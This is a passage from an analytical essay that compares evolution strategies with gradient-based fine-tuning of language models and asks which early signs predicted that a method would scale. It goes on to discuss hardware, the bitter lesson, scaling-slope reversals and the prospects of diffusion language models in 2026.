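ES also performed best on the other two models. Every method had the same number of training evaluations, and Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings for each reinforcement learning run but used the same settings for every ES run. ES also needs less memory because it doesn't use backpropagation. (The figures are from the original September 2025 version. A 2026 revision has two more authors.)

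The experiment disproved the claim that ES cannot search billions of weights. It was weaker evidence that ES is better than reinforcement learning, because the comparison used only one arithmetic task and depended on how well the researchers ran the rival methods. The team included Babak Hodjat and Risto Miikkulainen, who had forecast a breakthrough for evolution in 2018, so checks by other groups were especially valuable.

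### Closer comparisons with reinforcement learning

In January 2026, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley) reported a much smaller difference between ES and GRPO. GRPO scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, which covered two small models and four tasks. GRPO's lead was usually at most three or four points, but on Countdown with a small Llama model it scored 37.6% and ES scored 15.2%.

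Both studies tested Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown. ES led GRPO by 37.3% to 14.8% in the first study but trailed it by 53.0% to 56.4% in the second. Since both methods did better the second time, the training or scoring must have differed, but GRPO gained far more. A forecaster who had seen a new hill climber reverse the Royal Road result would have been wary of ES's original lead, because a better baseline could reverse that too.

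Later comparisons were also close. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a model with four billion weights on each of four tasks. After 300 steps, ES beat GRPO on all four by between 1.5 and 5.2 points, but they estimated that it had used about 11 times as much computation. With 100 steps and 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO, ES won on three tasks and lost on one by almost seven points. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DART-ES*, averaged results from five models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Plain ES scored 72.07%, GRPO 73.26% and an improved version of ES 73.53%.

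*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared ES and GRPO using equal computation and found that the better method depended on how many answers the model was allowed to give. The paper reports how often the first answer was correct and how often at least one of 32 answers was correct. The table shows averages over six tasks for the 7B model, and over four math tests for a 1.5B model that already specialized in reasoning.

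| Method | 7B model, one answer | 7B model, 32 answers | 1.5B model, one answer | 1.5B model, 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 60.1% | 83.0% | 47.7% | 77.4% |
| GRPO | 61.0% | 81.5% | 52.9% | 78.0% |
| ES | 59.6% | 83.1% | 49.9% | 78.9% |

GRPO did better when models gave one answer, and ES did better when they gave 32. GRPO tends to concentrate on a few ways of solving a problem, so it can lose correct solutions that the original model occasionally found, while ES mostly kept them. With 32 answers, ES gained only 0.1 to 1.8 points across four models, and on the 7B model its first answers got slightly worse. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), from Qiu's laboratory, reports the same advantage for ES when models can try many times. This advantage is useful when a program can pick out the correct answer, as in mathematics or coding, but much less useful to someone who asks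 a question once.

### Forgetting earlier skills

Abdi and colleagues' more serious criticism was that ES damages skills the model already has. As they trained a model on Countdown, they tested it on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. With ES, Countdown accuracy nearly stopped rising after 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 steps, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO.

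Hoy and colleagues found a milder version of the problem when they trained one model on four tasks in turn. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. But its score on a test of following instructions rose 2.2 points with ES and fell 1.3 points with GRPO.

They explain the large movement as a random walk. If a direction in weight space has no effect on the score, ES has no reason to move either way along it, but the random noise in each update moves the weights anyway. Over many steps the expected squared distance is:

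α² × *T* × *d* / *N*

Here α is the step size, *T* the number of steps, *d* the number of weights and *N* the population. For 100 steps with α = 0.00075, 4.02 billion weights and a population of 30, the formula gives a squared distance of about 7,540, or a distance of 87. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3, compared with 1.0 for GRPO.

The ES and GRPO updates were nearly orthogonal, yet the two models were about equally accurate. When Hoy and colleagues averaged the two sets of weights in various proportions, accuracy did not collapse at any of them. Both methods had apparently found the few changes that mattered for the task, and ES had also made many others that had little effect on it.

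Those extra changes sometimes harm other skills, but Ba and colleagues argue that a long random walk does not have to cause broad forgetting. They could undo most of the individual weight changes, starting with the smallest, before accuracy on the trained task fell noticeably. They also trained three models on GSM8K and tested them on five other tasks. With 32 answers per question, the average score rose under ES and fell under GRPO. But that measure favors ES, and on the 7B model the average for single answers fell by about half a point under ES.

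Ba and colleagues blame the earlier forgetting on small training sets, which a model can fit too closely. This is plausible, since Abdi's and Hoy's groups each used only 200 examples per task, while GSM8K has several thousand. But models trained with GRPO learned from the same 200 examples and forgot much less. The evidence suggests that ES can preserve earlier skills but needs more data or earlier stopping to do so reliably.

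### Why so few copies are enough

The forecast of billions of evaluations assumed that every weight mattered equally. The error might instead depend on only 1,000 directions in weight space, a number called the effective dimension. If the error forms a round bowl in those directions, a step of the best length with 30 copies removes about 30/1,030, or 2.9%, of the remaining error. About 34 steps, or 1,000 evaluations, would then cut the error by 63%, whether the model had a million weights or seven billion.

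Qiu and colleagues suggested low effective dimension as a possible explanation but did not test it. Research on other methods provides good evidence for it. In 2020 Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues showed that fine-tuning often works even when it can move the weights only within a small, randomly chosen part of weight space.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, went further and left all the weights unchanged. They trained one list of numbers per layer and added it to the layer's output, using the same list for every input. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, this meant training about 40,000 numbers, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA, a common method that trains small matrices alongside the original weights. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, average accuracy was 62.0% without adaptation, 74.5% with LoRA and 74.6% with the constant shift. Since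 the shift is the same for every question, the model's ability to distinguish between questions must come from its original weights. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the model already had the skills and the shift only helped it use them.

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) offer a related explanation: useful weights are so common near those of a large pretrained model that a search can find them by guessing. They added random noise to the weights of pretrained Qwen models and counted how often a task score improved. The share of successful perturbations rose steadily as the models grew from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. Most of these perturbations improved the model on one task and made it worse on others.

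Gan and Isola then turned guessing into a training method that tries up to 5,000 random perturbations, keeps the best 50, and has the 50 resulting models vote on each answer. With equal training compute, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES on models with up to eight billion weights. Part of the success came from the voting. When Gan and Isola added voting over 50 answers to the other methods, all three improved and the differences between methods shrank. Many of the gains were also shallow. On GSM8K, a 3B model gained 19.0 points from putting answers it could already produce into the required format and 12.3 points from solving more problems.

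This makes the ES results weaker evidence for evolution. Gan, who also co-wrote the original ES study, and Isola argue that once a model has had enough pretraining, it doesn't much matter whether people adapt it with gradients, evolution or guessing. In 2001 Jürgen Schmidhuber, Sepp Hochreiter and Yoshua Bengio observed that random guessing could solve some popular benchmarks, and took it as a sign that the benchmarks were too easy. Here the tasks are hard for an untrained network, but pretraining has made them easy.

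Guessing doesn't always work, even on pretrained models. Gröger and colleagues repeated the search on GSM8K with 300 perturbations at each of several noise levels and found lasting improvements in 12 of 18 models. They also measured how far they could change the size or direction of a trained shift before it lost half its benefit. For nine behaviors, such as answering in a particular language or style, the search found no improvements where this range was narrowest and succeeded in 17% of cases where the range was widest.

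If good weights are more common around large models, ES should also need fewer copies to train them. Ba and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with three models and four population sizes. The table shows the average training reward after 300 steps.

| Model | 8 copies | 16 copies | 32 copies | 64 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.442 | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.529 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.845 | 0.844 |
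| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.903 |

Using 16 copies instead of 64 lowered the smallest model's score by 0.035 and the largest model's by only 0.003. The round-bowl calculation predicts the opposite. But the larger models already got most problems right, which left less room for a difference to show. A harder task for the 3B model would be a better test.

### Learning from copies that are all worse

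Dense good solutions can't be the whole explanation, because ES keeps improving a model even when none of the noisy copies it tries is better. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), from Qiu's laboratory, compared each copy with the model it came from. At the start of training on Countdown or small Sudoku puzzles, many copies were better than the model. Later, all 30 were usually worse, but the model still improved. The Berlin group's original rule, which kept a change only if the result was no worse, would have rejected all of these copies.

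In a model with billions of weights, random perturbations all have almost exactly the same length, so they lower each copy's score by about the same amount. That shared loss cancels out when ES compares each score with the average. The small differences that remain reflect how far each copy's noise happened to point in a direction that improves the score.

Averaging across the copies keeps the useful part of each step and shrinks the rest. But with seven billion weights and 30 copies, the irrelevant part is still about √(7 × 10⁹ / 30), or 15,000, times as long as the useful part. The model still works because moving the weights in most directions barely changes the score. Once the irrelevant part is small enough to do little harm, adding more copies doesn't help. In Dailey and colleagues' Sudoku test, that happened at about 30 copies.

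They also tried smaller noise, which produced more copies that beat the original model but slowed training because the differences in score were too small to measure reliably. Following only the best copy, with its noise scaled down to the size of a normal step, also worked less well than averaging all 30.

This method looks much like the ES of 2017, because the useful part of each step points along the gradient. It roughly estimates what backpropagation would compute, though Dailey and colleagues call it a new kind of optimization. Nearby good solutions probably help at the start of training, and low effective dimension lets the rough estimate keep working after those solutions run out. The same effect appeared in a network with 60,000 weights trained from scratch to recognize digits, so it doesn't require pretraining, at least on an easy task.

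### Training from scratch with a million copies

Training a language model from random weights is much harder for ES. One practical obstacle is that each copy of the model has its own version of every weight, so a graphics processor has to do a separate multiplication for each copy and spends most of its time moving data. Sarkar and colleagues' EGGROLL method avoids this by using noise with a simpler structure.

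Most of a network's weights are in matrices. Instead of drawing a random number for every entry, EGGROLL can draw one short list *A* for the rows and another, *B*, for the columns, and multiply them. With *A* = (1, 2) and *B* = (3, −1), the noise matrix has the rows (3, −1) and (6, −2). A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, but its noise needs only 8,192 random numbers. (EGGROLL can also add together several such products, and the number of products is called the rank.)

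The processor never has to build the noise matrix. To apply the example matrix to the input (1, 1), it multiplies the input by *B*, which gives 3 − 1 = 2, and then multiplies *A* by 2, which gives (2, 4). The full matrix gives the same result. Multiplying by the original weights takes the most computation, but it uses the same matrix for every copy, so the processor can handle all the copies together. This made training with large populations about a hundred times faster for models with a billion weights. Each update adds up the noise from many copies, so it isn't limited to simple patterns.

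Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small six-layer recurrent network, which reads text one character at a time and carries a memory forward. Every weight was stored as an eight-bit integer, a format that is awkward for backpropagation. The researchers tried populations from 2 to 1,048,576 and found that large ones were necessary. The network's best score on new text was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by backpropagation. Lower is better, and these scores correspond to average probabilities of about 9.5% and 8.4% for the correct next byte.

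The two networks had different designs and number formats, so the comparison doesn't show that ES trains networks better than backpropagation. It also didn't give the two methods equal computation. Sarkar and colleagues kept the data batch at 16 while increasing the population, so the work per step grew with the number of copies. If each copy reads one sequence, the largest population takes over a million forward passes per step. Backpropagation on 16 sequences takes about as much computation as 48 forward passes.

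Both scores are also poor by the standards of large models. GPT-3's loss is about 0.6 bits per byte if a token averages four bytes, although it was measured on different text. The experiment shows that ES can train a language model from scratch in a format poorly suited to backpropagation. A fair test of scaling would train the same design with both methods at several sizes and plot the loss against total computation.

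### How the starting point changes the verdict

ES improved a pretrained model with seven billion weights using 30 copies, but its best result on a small network trained from scratch used a million copies. A forecaster who asked only whether ES scales to large networks could have defended either answer. The pessimists of 2017 had measured ES on networks that started from random weights, and no one has proved them wrong about those networks. They were wrong to treat the number of weights as the measure of difficulty regardless of where the search began.

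Pretraining with backpropagation supplied the better starting point. Gan and Isola's guessing method scored near zero on models of every size without pretraining, and it gained little on the smallest pretrained models. Gröger and colleagues tested a model with seven billion weights at 15 stages of its training and saw the starting point improve. After nine billion tokens, a constant shift already raised the model's accuracy at classifying text from 57% to 86%. On science questions, the same technique did no better than always giving the most common answer until the model had been trained on more than 105 billion tokens.

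ES may therefore become more useful as pretrained models improve, but those models would improve mainly through more gradient descent. The usefulness of ES also probably has a limit. Gan and Isola found that the gains from guessing levelled off with larger models and more guesses, and they suspect that skills far beyond the original model's lie outside the region where good weights are common. Published tests of ES have used models with up to 14 billion weights, mostly on tasks the models could already partly do. Using ES to teach a large model something its pretraining did not cover would test whether ES can add new abilities or only bring out those that gradient descent has already produced.

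## Which early signs separated the methods that scaled

People who forecast the future of evolutionary computation usually had good evidence available, but also bad evidence that looked just as persuasive. Faster computers, industrial applications and the example of nature all seemed to favor the field. Comparing evolutionary methods with neural networks at several dates, using only what people could have known at each date, helps show which evidence deserved more weight.

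### The signs at four dates

The table pairs neural networks with a prominent evolutionary method at each date: genetic algorithms and genetic programming (GA/GP) in 1995, NEAT in 2005, genetic programming (GP) in 2010, and OpenAI's evolution strategy (ES) in 2017. "Part" means the evidence was mixed or narrow, "No" means it was mostly unfavorable, and a dash means there was no good evidence either way. The last four signs, which people often cite, turn out to be misleading.

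| Sign | Networks 1995 | GA/GP 1995 | Networks 2005 | NEAT 2005 | Networks 2010 | GP 2010 | Networks 2017 | ES 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats simple rivals at equal cost | Part | No | Part | – | Part | No | Yes | Part |
| A curve predicts a larger run | Part | – | Part | – | Part | – | Yes | – |
| Learning signal stays cheap as size grows | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
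| More data brings gains | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Later work reuses the results | No | No | No | No | Part | No | Yes | No |
| Outsiders set the tests | Part | Part | Part | Part | Part | Part | Yes | Yes |
| Paying users | Part | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | Part |
| Biological analogy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Many papers or prizes | – | – | No | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
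| Heavy funding | Yes | Part | No | – | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enthusiastic experts | Part | Yes | No | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At every date, neural networks needed less computation than evolutionary methods to get a learning signal. Researchers could have known this well before 1995, from Rechenberg's 1971 result and the spread of backpropagation after 1986. But "Yes" is generous to the networks of 1995, because their learning signal faded as it passed back through many layers. The signal's strength mattered as well as the computation needed to get it.

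Comparing a method with simple rivals was most useful as a check on optimism. By 1995, genetic methods had lost most of their published tests against hill climbing, including the Royal Road test. Neural networks did somewhat better. They read digits well, but trailed hidden Markov models in speech recognition. Such comparisons did not clearly favor networks until the speech results of 2011.

The dashes for curves and data are also useful to a forecaster. In 1993, Bell Labs published a method for predicting the results of a larger training run, and drawing a similar curve for a family of evolved circuits would have needed no new theory. Researchers who expect to gain from faster computers have good reason to measure how much they gain. A missing curve should therefore reduce confidence in a forecast of large gains, though it doesn't show that the gains are small. The data sign is less fair,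 because someone evolving an antenna uses a simulator instead of a training set. Still, it pointed to a real advantage for networks, since the supply of digital text and images was growing regardless of what AI researchers did.

Reuse of earlier solutions came too late to serve as an early sign. Millhouse and colleagues report that several people at the 2021 Santa Fe workshop observed that ideas in evolutionary computation carried over from earlier work, but specific solutions rarely did. That observation is newer than any date in the table, so the scores are based on the cases themselves. Koza's circuits each grew from a nearly empty embryo, and NEAT started every run without hidden units. But neural networks in 1995 and 2005 also usually started from random weights.

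The workshop report gives two explanations for the lack of reuse. The first is that evolutionary computation has few standard ways to represent a solution. A network trained on photographs can be the starting point for another image network, but an evolved filter is no help in designing a lens. The second is that many people in the field care more about how evolution works than about solving practical problems. If the first explanation is right, reuse helped cause the later growth of neural networks as well as being a sign of it, because each pretrained model gave the next project a better starting point.

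Outside tests and paying users barely separated the two families. These signs are good evidence that a result is real, since a bank notices misread checks and a factory notices a bad schedule, but they are little help in predicting how a method would perform with a hundred times more computing.

### Signs that misled

The biological analogy could not show which method would scale, because neural networks were inspired by brains and evolutionary computation by the process that produced brains.

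Expert enthusiasm was a less reliable sign. It was lowest for neural networks around 2005, a few years before they began to pull ahead, and high for genetic programming in 2010. Funding was no more reliable. BEACON received more than Canada's neural network program just before ImageNet, and Sentient failed despite its venture funding.

Paper counts and prizes were poor early signs of which methods would scale. Paper counts mostly measure how many people work on a subject, and genetic programming's bibliography kept growing while the programs the method evolved stayed small. The field's annual prize recognized only successes, so it didn't show how often the methods failed. Hinton's Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks came in 2024, long after it could have helped a forecaster.

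### Hardware that suited one method

Perhaps neural networks won only because they suited the machines that people happened to build. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

Deep networks are Hooker's main example of an idea that lost this lottery for decades. Training them is mostly matrix multiplication, which ordinary processors do inefficiently because they work through instructions one after another and spend much of their time moving data to and from memory. Graphics processors, developed for video games and animation, can do many simple multiplications at once. Hooker notes that in 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats, and a year later another group solved the same task with two cores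 and four graphics processors.

Hooker's argument about hardware explains much of the delay between backpropagation and ImageNet, and suggests that evolutionary computation could still scale on the right hardware. But Hooker doesn't discuss evolutionary computation, and concedes that it is hard to tell how an idea would have fared on different hardware.

The history gives some help, because evolutionary computation often had machines and software that suited it. Lisp was one of the two dominant programming languages in AI until the mid-1990s, and Hooker notes that it made neural networks cumbersome to write. It suited Koza's work, since he evolved Lisp programs on a Lisp workstation. His later cluster and OpenAI's ES both used ordinary processors efficiently.

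Genetic programming had a disadvantage on graphics processors, but Galop's huge populations have not yet produced evidence that removing it improves results much. Hardware therefore explains the late rise of neural networks well, but it only partly explains the weakness of genetic programming and hardly explains the weakness of evolution strategies.

### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. In chess, a program that relied on massive search defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people play. About 20 years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that contained expert knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

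Evolution seems to fit this description very well. It is a general search method, needs little knowledge of the problem, and can use thousands of processors at once. Someone applying Sutton's argument in 1995 might even have preferred genetic programming to convolutional networks, because people had built knowledge of images into the networks' layers. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and doesn't mention evolution.

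The argument is a good reason to distrust hand-written rules, but it does not provide a way to rank general methods. Random guessing, for example, is general and can use any amount of computing. To choose between general methods, a forecaster has to know how much each one improves with an extra unit of computing, which the first three signs in the table are meant to estimate.

### Unequal money and talent

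Another possibility is that networks pulled ahead because more people worked on them. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes how this could happen. Once researchers regard a kind of model as promising, they do more follow-up work on it and tune it more, which improves its results. People then take those results as proof that the model was better all along.

That account fits the years after 2012 much better than the years before. The speech and ImageNet results came from a small community that had trouble publishing, when evolutionary computation was at least as well funded. After 2012, effort and results rose together, so it is hard to separate cause from effect.

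Results from laboratories that backed both approaches partly test whether uneven effort explains the gap. Google gave evolution and reinforcement learning the same resources in architecture search, and the two performed about equally well. OpenAI and Uber had plenty of computers and capable people who wanted evolution to work, but they could not reduce the number of evaluations that ES needed to train a large network from scratch. Uneven effort probably widened the gap, but nobody can say by how much without yearly figures for the staff and spending behind each method.

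### Rankings that reversed with size

The signs come from a single contest, so they need to be tested on other methods. Competing neural network designs allow such a test, because researchers have trained many of them at several sizes.

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained more than 100 language models using ten designs. One was the Evolved Transformer, which came from an evolutionary search for improvements to the ordinary transformer. Another was the Performer, which needs less computation to process long texts. The table shows their scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

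| Model size | Transformer | Evolved Transformer | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 56.9 | 57.1 | 48.8 |
| Small | 65.3 | 66.2 | 51.1 |
| Base | 74.0 | 70.5 | 53.4 |
| Large | 78.3 | 77.1 | 52.4 |
| Extra large | 81.5 | 78.3 | – |

The Evolved Transformer led at the two smallest sizes, but by less than one point, which could easily be noise. The ordinary transformer was clearly ahead at the three larger sizes, so anyone who tested only the two smallest would have chosen the Evolved Transformer and missed the better model. The Performer trailed from the start and then stopped improving.

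Tay and colleagues also fitted a line to each design's results. The slope of accuracy after fine-tuning against computation was 0.28 for the transformer, 0.22 for the Evolved Transformer and 0.05 for the Performer. It was −0.12 for their version of ALBERT, which reuses the same weights in every layer and got worse as it grew. No design had a steeper slope than the ordinary transformer, although some beat it at particular sizes.

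These slopes are rough. Each design had at most five sizes, and the training recipe closely followed one Google had developed for ordinary transformers. The reversal is still a real example of the danger the Bell Labs group illustrated in 1993, and it weakens the first sign in the table.

### When the gap grows with computing

A difference in slope can matter far more than a difference at any one size. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove falls as *C*^(−*a*) for the better method and as *C*^(−*b*) for its rival, where *C* is the amount of computing. The rival then needs more computing to reach the same loss, by a factor that grows as:

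*C*^(*a*/*b* − 1)

If *a* is 0.10 and *b* is 0.08, the exponent is 0.25, so the factor grows tenfold whenever *C* grows 10,000-fold. A method with a fivefold advantage in a small experiment would have a fiftyfold advantage in a run 10,000 times larger. If *a* and *b* are equal, the advantage doesn't change with *C*.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a growing gap of this kind between transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that led language modeling before them. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a modern transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At the level of computing common in 2017, it needed about 77 times as much. In contrast, restoring several early transformer components to a modern transformer made it less efficient but hardly changed how quickly its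 loss fell as computing increased.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to the amount of compute used in 2023. They estimated that the move from LSTMs to early transformers had made training 352 times as efficient at that scale, while the other changes they counted had together made it about ten times as efficient. Most of the progress would therefore have been very hard to detect in a small experiment.

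The estimate extends far beyond the data, since the largest network in these experiments had 29 million weights. Researchers also know much less about how to scale LSTMs than transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap. Several earlier studies, including Baidu's, found that changing the design seldom changes the slope, although another study found the same contrast between LSTMs and transformers in speech. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless treats it as settled that progress in AI algorithms has favored large scales. It considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm brings no gain until developers have enough computing power to use it.

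These studies support measuring slopes, but they also expose a weakness in the early signs. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms might do worse than their rivals in small tests and better in large ones, so a forecaster who insisted on an early win would reject them. The amount of computation needed to get a learning signal doesn't help here either. LSTMs and transformers both learn by backpropagation, so a forecaster can use this sign to choose neural networks over evolution, but not to decide which neural network to build.

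### Few cases and hindsight

The table has eight columns but compares only two families of methods, and their scores at different dates are closely related. If each of the seven main signs had favored one family at random, we would expect three or four to favor the winner, so the number of favorable signs is weak evidence. The learning signal deserves more trust than the others because it has a known mechanism and Zhang, Clune and Stanley measured the predicted effect on a real network.

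Hindsight also affects which signs and which methods go into the table. Support vector machines would have scored well in 2005, and a forecaster could have wrongly ranked them above neural networks. One sign against them was that the usual training methods compare pairs of examples, so the work can grow with the square of the number of examples. But that weakness is much easier to pick out now than it was when data sets were small.

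Anyone who applied the signs strictly would have rejected neural networks in 1995, when only two signs clearly favored them, and again in 2005. The evidence became strong around 2011, early enough to help a company choose a speech recognizer but far too late to help a student choose a career. The signs are better for testing confident forecasts than for deciding to stop funding a field. Canada's program spent little to support neural network research when most experts had dismissed it.

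Some researchers would also object that evolutionary computation was never mainly a race to build AI. Holland wanted a general theory of adaptation. At the Santa Fe workshop, according to Millhouse and colleagues, David Krakauer asked whether the field aimed to use evolution for computing or to understand living systems. Stanley argued there that it mattered little whether a final algorithm was clearly evolutionary, as long as it had evolution's main advantages. He thought changing environments, limited resources and "good enough" standards for survival could all help other kinds of algorithm.

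This is a fair defense of the field, and the table doesn't count ideas that spread this way. But the defense doesn't apply to the forecasts of Koza, de Garis and Miikkulainen, who all predicted what the methods themselves would achieve.

### Diffusion language models in 2026

The same signs can help judge a method whose future is still open, such as masked diffusion for language models. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time from left to right. A masked diffusion model learns by filling in randomly hidden tokens. To write, it starts with blanks and fills in several at a time, usually beginning with those it is most confident about, which can be much faster. Diffusion models still use transformers and backpropagation, so their success would replace left-to-right writing but not gradient descent.

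| Sign | Score in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Beats the standard rival at equal cost | No for training, yes for speed |
| A curve predicts a larger run | Yes |
| Learning signal stays cheap as size grows | Yes |
| More data brings gains | Yes |
| Later work reuses the results | Part |
| Outsiders set the tests | Part |
| Paying users | Yes |

The best evidence on training compute comes from Wang, He and colleagues' *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026). They trained about 1,700 models and measured how much more compute diffusion needs to reach the same loss as an autoregressive model.

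| Diffusion model | Computing needed, relative to autoregressive |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once, older way of scoring | 17.8 times |
| Same models, exact scoring | 12.8 times |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 times |
| Blocks of 32, separate encoder and decoder | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 8, separate encoder and decoder | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4, separate encoder and decoder | 3.0 times |

The first improvement came only from changing how the loss was measured. Earlier studies had used an upper bound on the loss, averaged over random orders of filling in the blanks, although the models do not generate text in random order. Wang and colleagues scored the same models in the order they use to generate text.

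The other improvements changed the models. The block versions generate text one block at a time, from left to right, and use diffusion only within each block. The last three also use one part of the network to process the finished text and another to fill in the blanks. Smaller blocks take less compute to train, but a model with one-token blocks would be autoregressive, so diffusion models are catching up partly by becoming more like autoregressive ones.

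Wang and colleagues tested their curves' predictions on larger runs, which was never done with Koza's record. They fitted the curves to runs of up to 10²⁰ operations, then trained three kinds of model with three times as much computing. All three had losses about 1.1% higher than predicted, but the gaps between them were very close to the predicted gaps. For blocks of 16, the predicted difference in loss from the autoregressive model was 0.257 and the measured difference was 0.262.

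The slopes suggest that diffusion's disadvantage will last. The loss fell with an exponent of 0.0618 for autoregressive models and 0.0627 for diffusion with blocks of four, so the threefold gap should change very slowly. Diffusion over the whole text had a steeper exponent, 0.0659, but even if both curves continued unchanged, it would need more than 10¹⁶ times as much computing as the largest fitted runs to catch up with autoregressive models. That extrapolation is far too long to trust, particularly since every run used the same random seed and learning rate, but it doesn't support the idea that diffusion will soon overtake.

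Other studies disagree about the long-run trend. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) suggests that uniform diffusion, which replaces tokens with random ones instead of blanks, could eventually scale better than autoregressive training. That conclusion relies on models with at most 570 million weights and on combining results from separate studies. In contrast, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) concludes that diffusion has a higher floor on the loss and needs two to five times as much training text, though part of that higher floor comes from the older way of scoring.

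Loss may also be the wrong basis for comparison. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of model with 1.7 billion weights each. After fine-tuning, the uniform diffusion model beat the autoregressive one on GSM8K's school math problems despite its worse loss. This is only one test, but it shows why loss curves alone can't establish which method is better.

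Data efficiency could become the strongest argument for diffusion. Two studies that Wang and colleagues cite found that masked diffusion eventually overtakes autoregressive training when both make many passes over the same limited text. This would matter a great deal to a developer with plenty of computing power but no new text.

Diffusion gets only a partial score for reuse because some of what its researchers reuse comes from the rival autoregressive method. Several groups now train with blocks, but at least one large diffusion model is built on a pretrained autoregressive network.

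Diffusion models already have customers. Inception says in *Introducing Mercury 2.5* that thousands of developers and dozens of businesses use Mercury 2. Mercury 3, released in October 2026, writes 1,068 tokens per second. Hiner (2026), in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*, places it level with Anthropic's and OpenAI's low- and mid-tier models. The benchmark results come from Inception, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Inception's Mercury 3*, so the score for outside tests is only partial.

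Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* says that "text diffusion scales" because Mercury 3 is over 40 times larger than Mercury 1 and far more capable. This comparison has the same weakness as Koza's five computers, because the company could have improved its data and methods as it increased the model's size. Mercury 2's place on TIME's list of the best inventions of 2026 should not count as evidence that the method scales.

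Hardware is less of an obstacle to text diffusion than it seemed. Mercury 3 gets its speed from ordinary Nvidia processors, although *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warned that chips designed around today's transformers might hold the method back. Wang and colleagues explain that writing one token at a time leaves much of such a processor idle, while filling in a block of tokens gives it more work for each piece of data it fetches.

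The outcome may therefore depend on how much developers spend on running models relative to training them. Wang and colleagues cite open diffusion models that generate text about 2.5 times as fast as autoregressive ones with similar accuracy. If that speed cut running costs by 60% and training cost three times as much, diffusion would be cheaper overall once developers spent more than about 3.3 times as much on running an autoregressive model as on training it. With blocks of 32 and training 7.8 times as expensive, the threshold would be about 11 times.

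On this evidence, diffusion will probably be used more for tasks where speed matters most, such as voice assistants and quick coding help, while the most capable models will probably remain autoregressive for the next few years. A matched comparison with 100 times as much computing would be the best reason to revise that forecast, especially if it used a limited supply of text and showed that the gap had closed.
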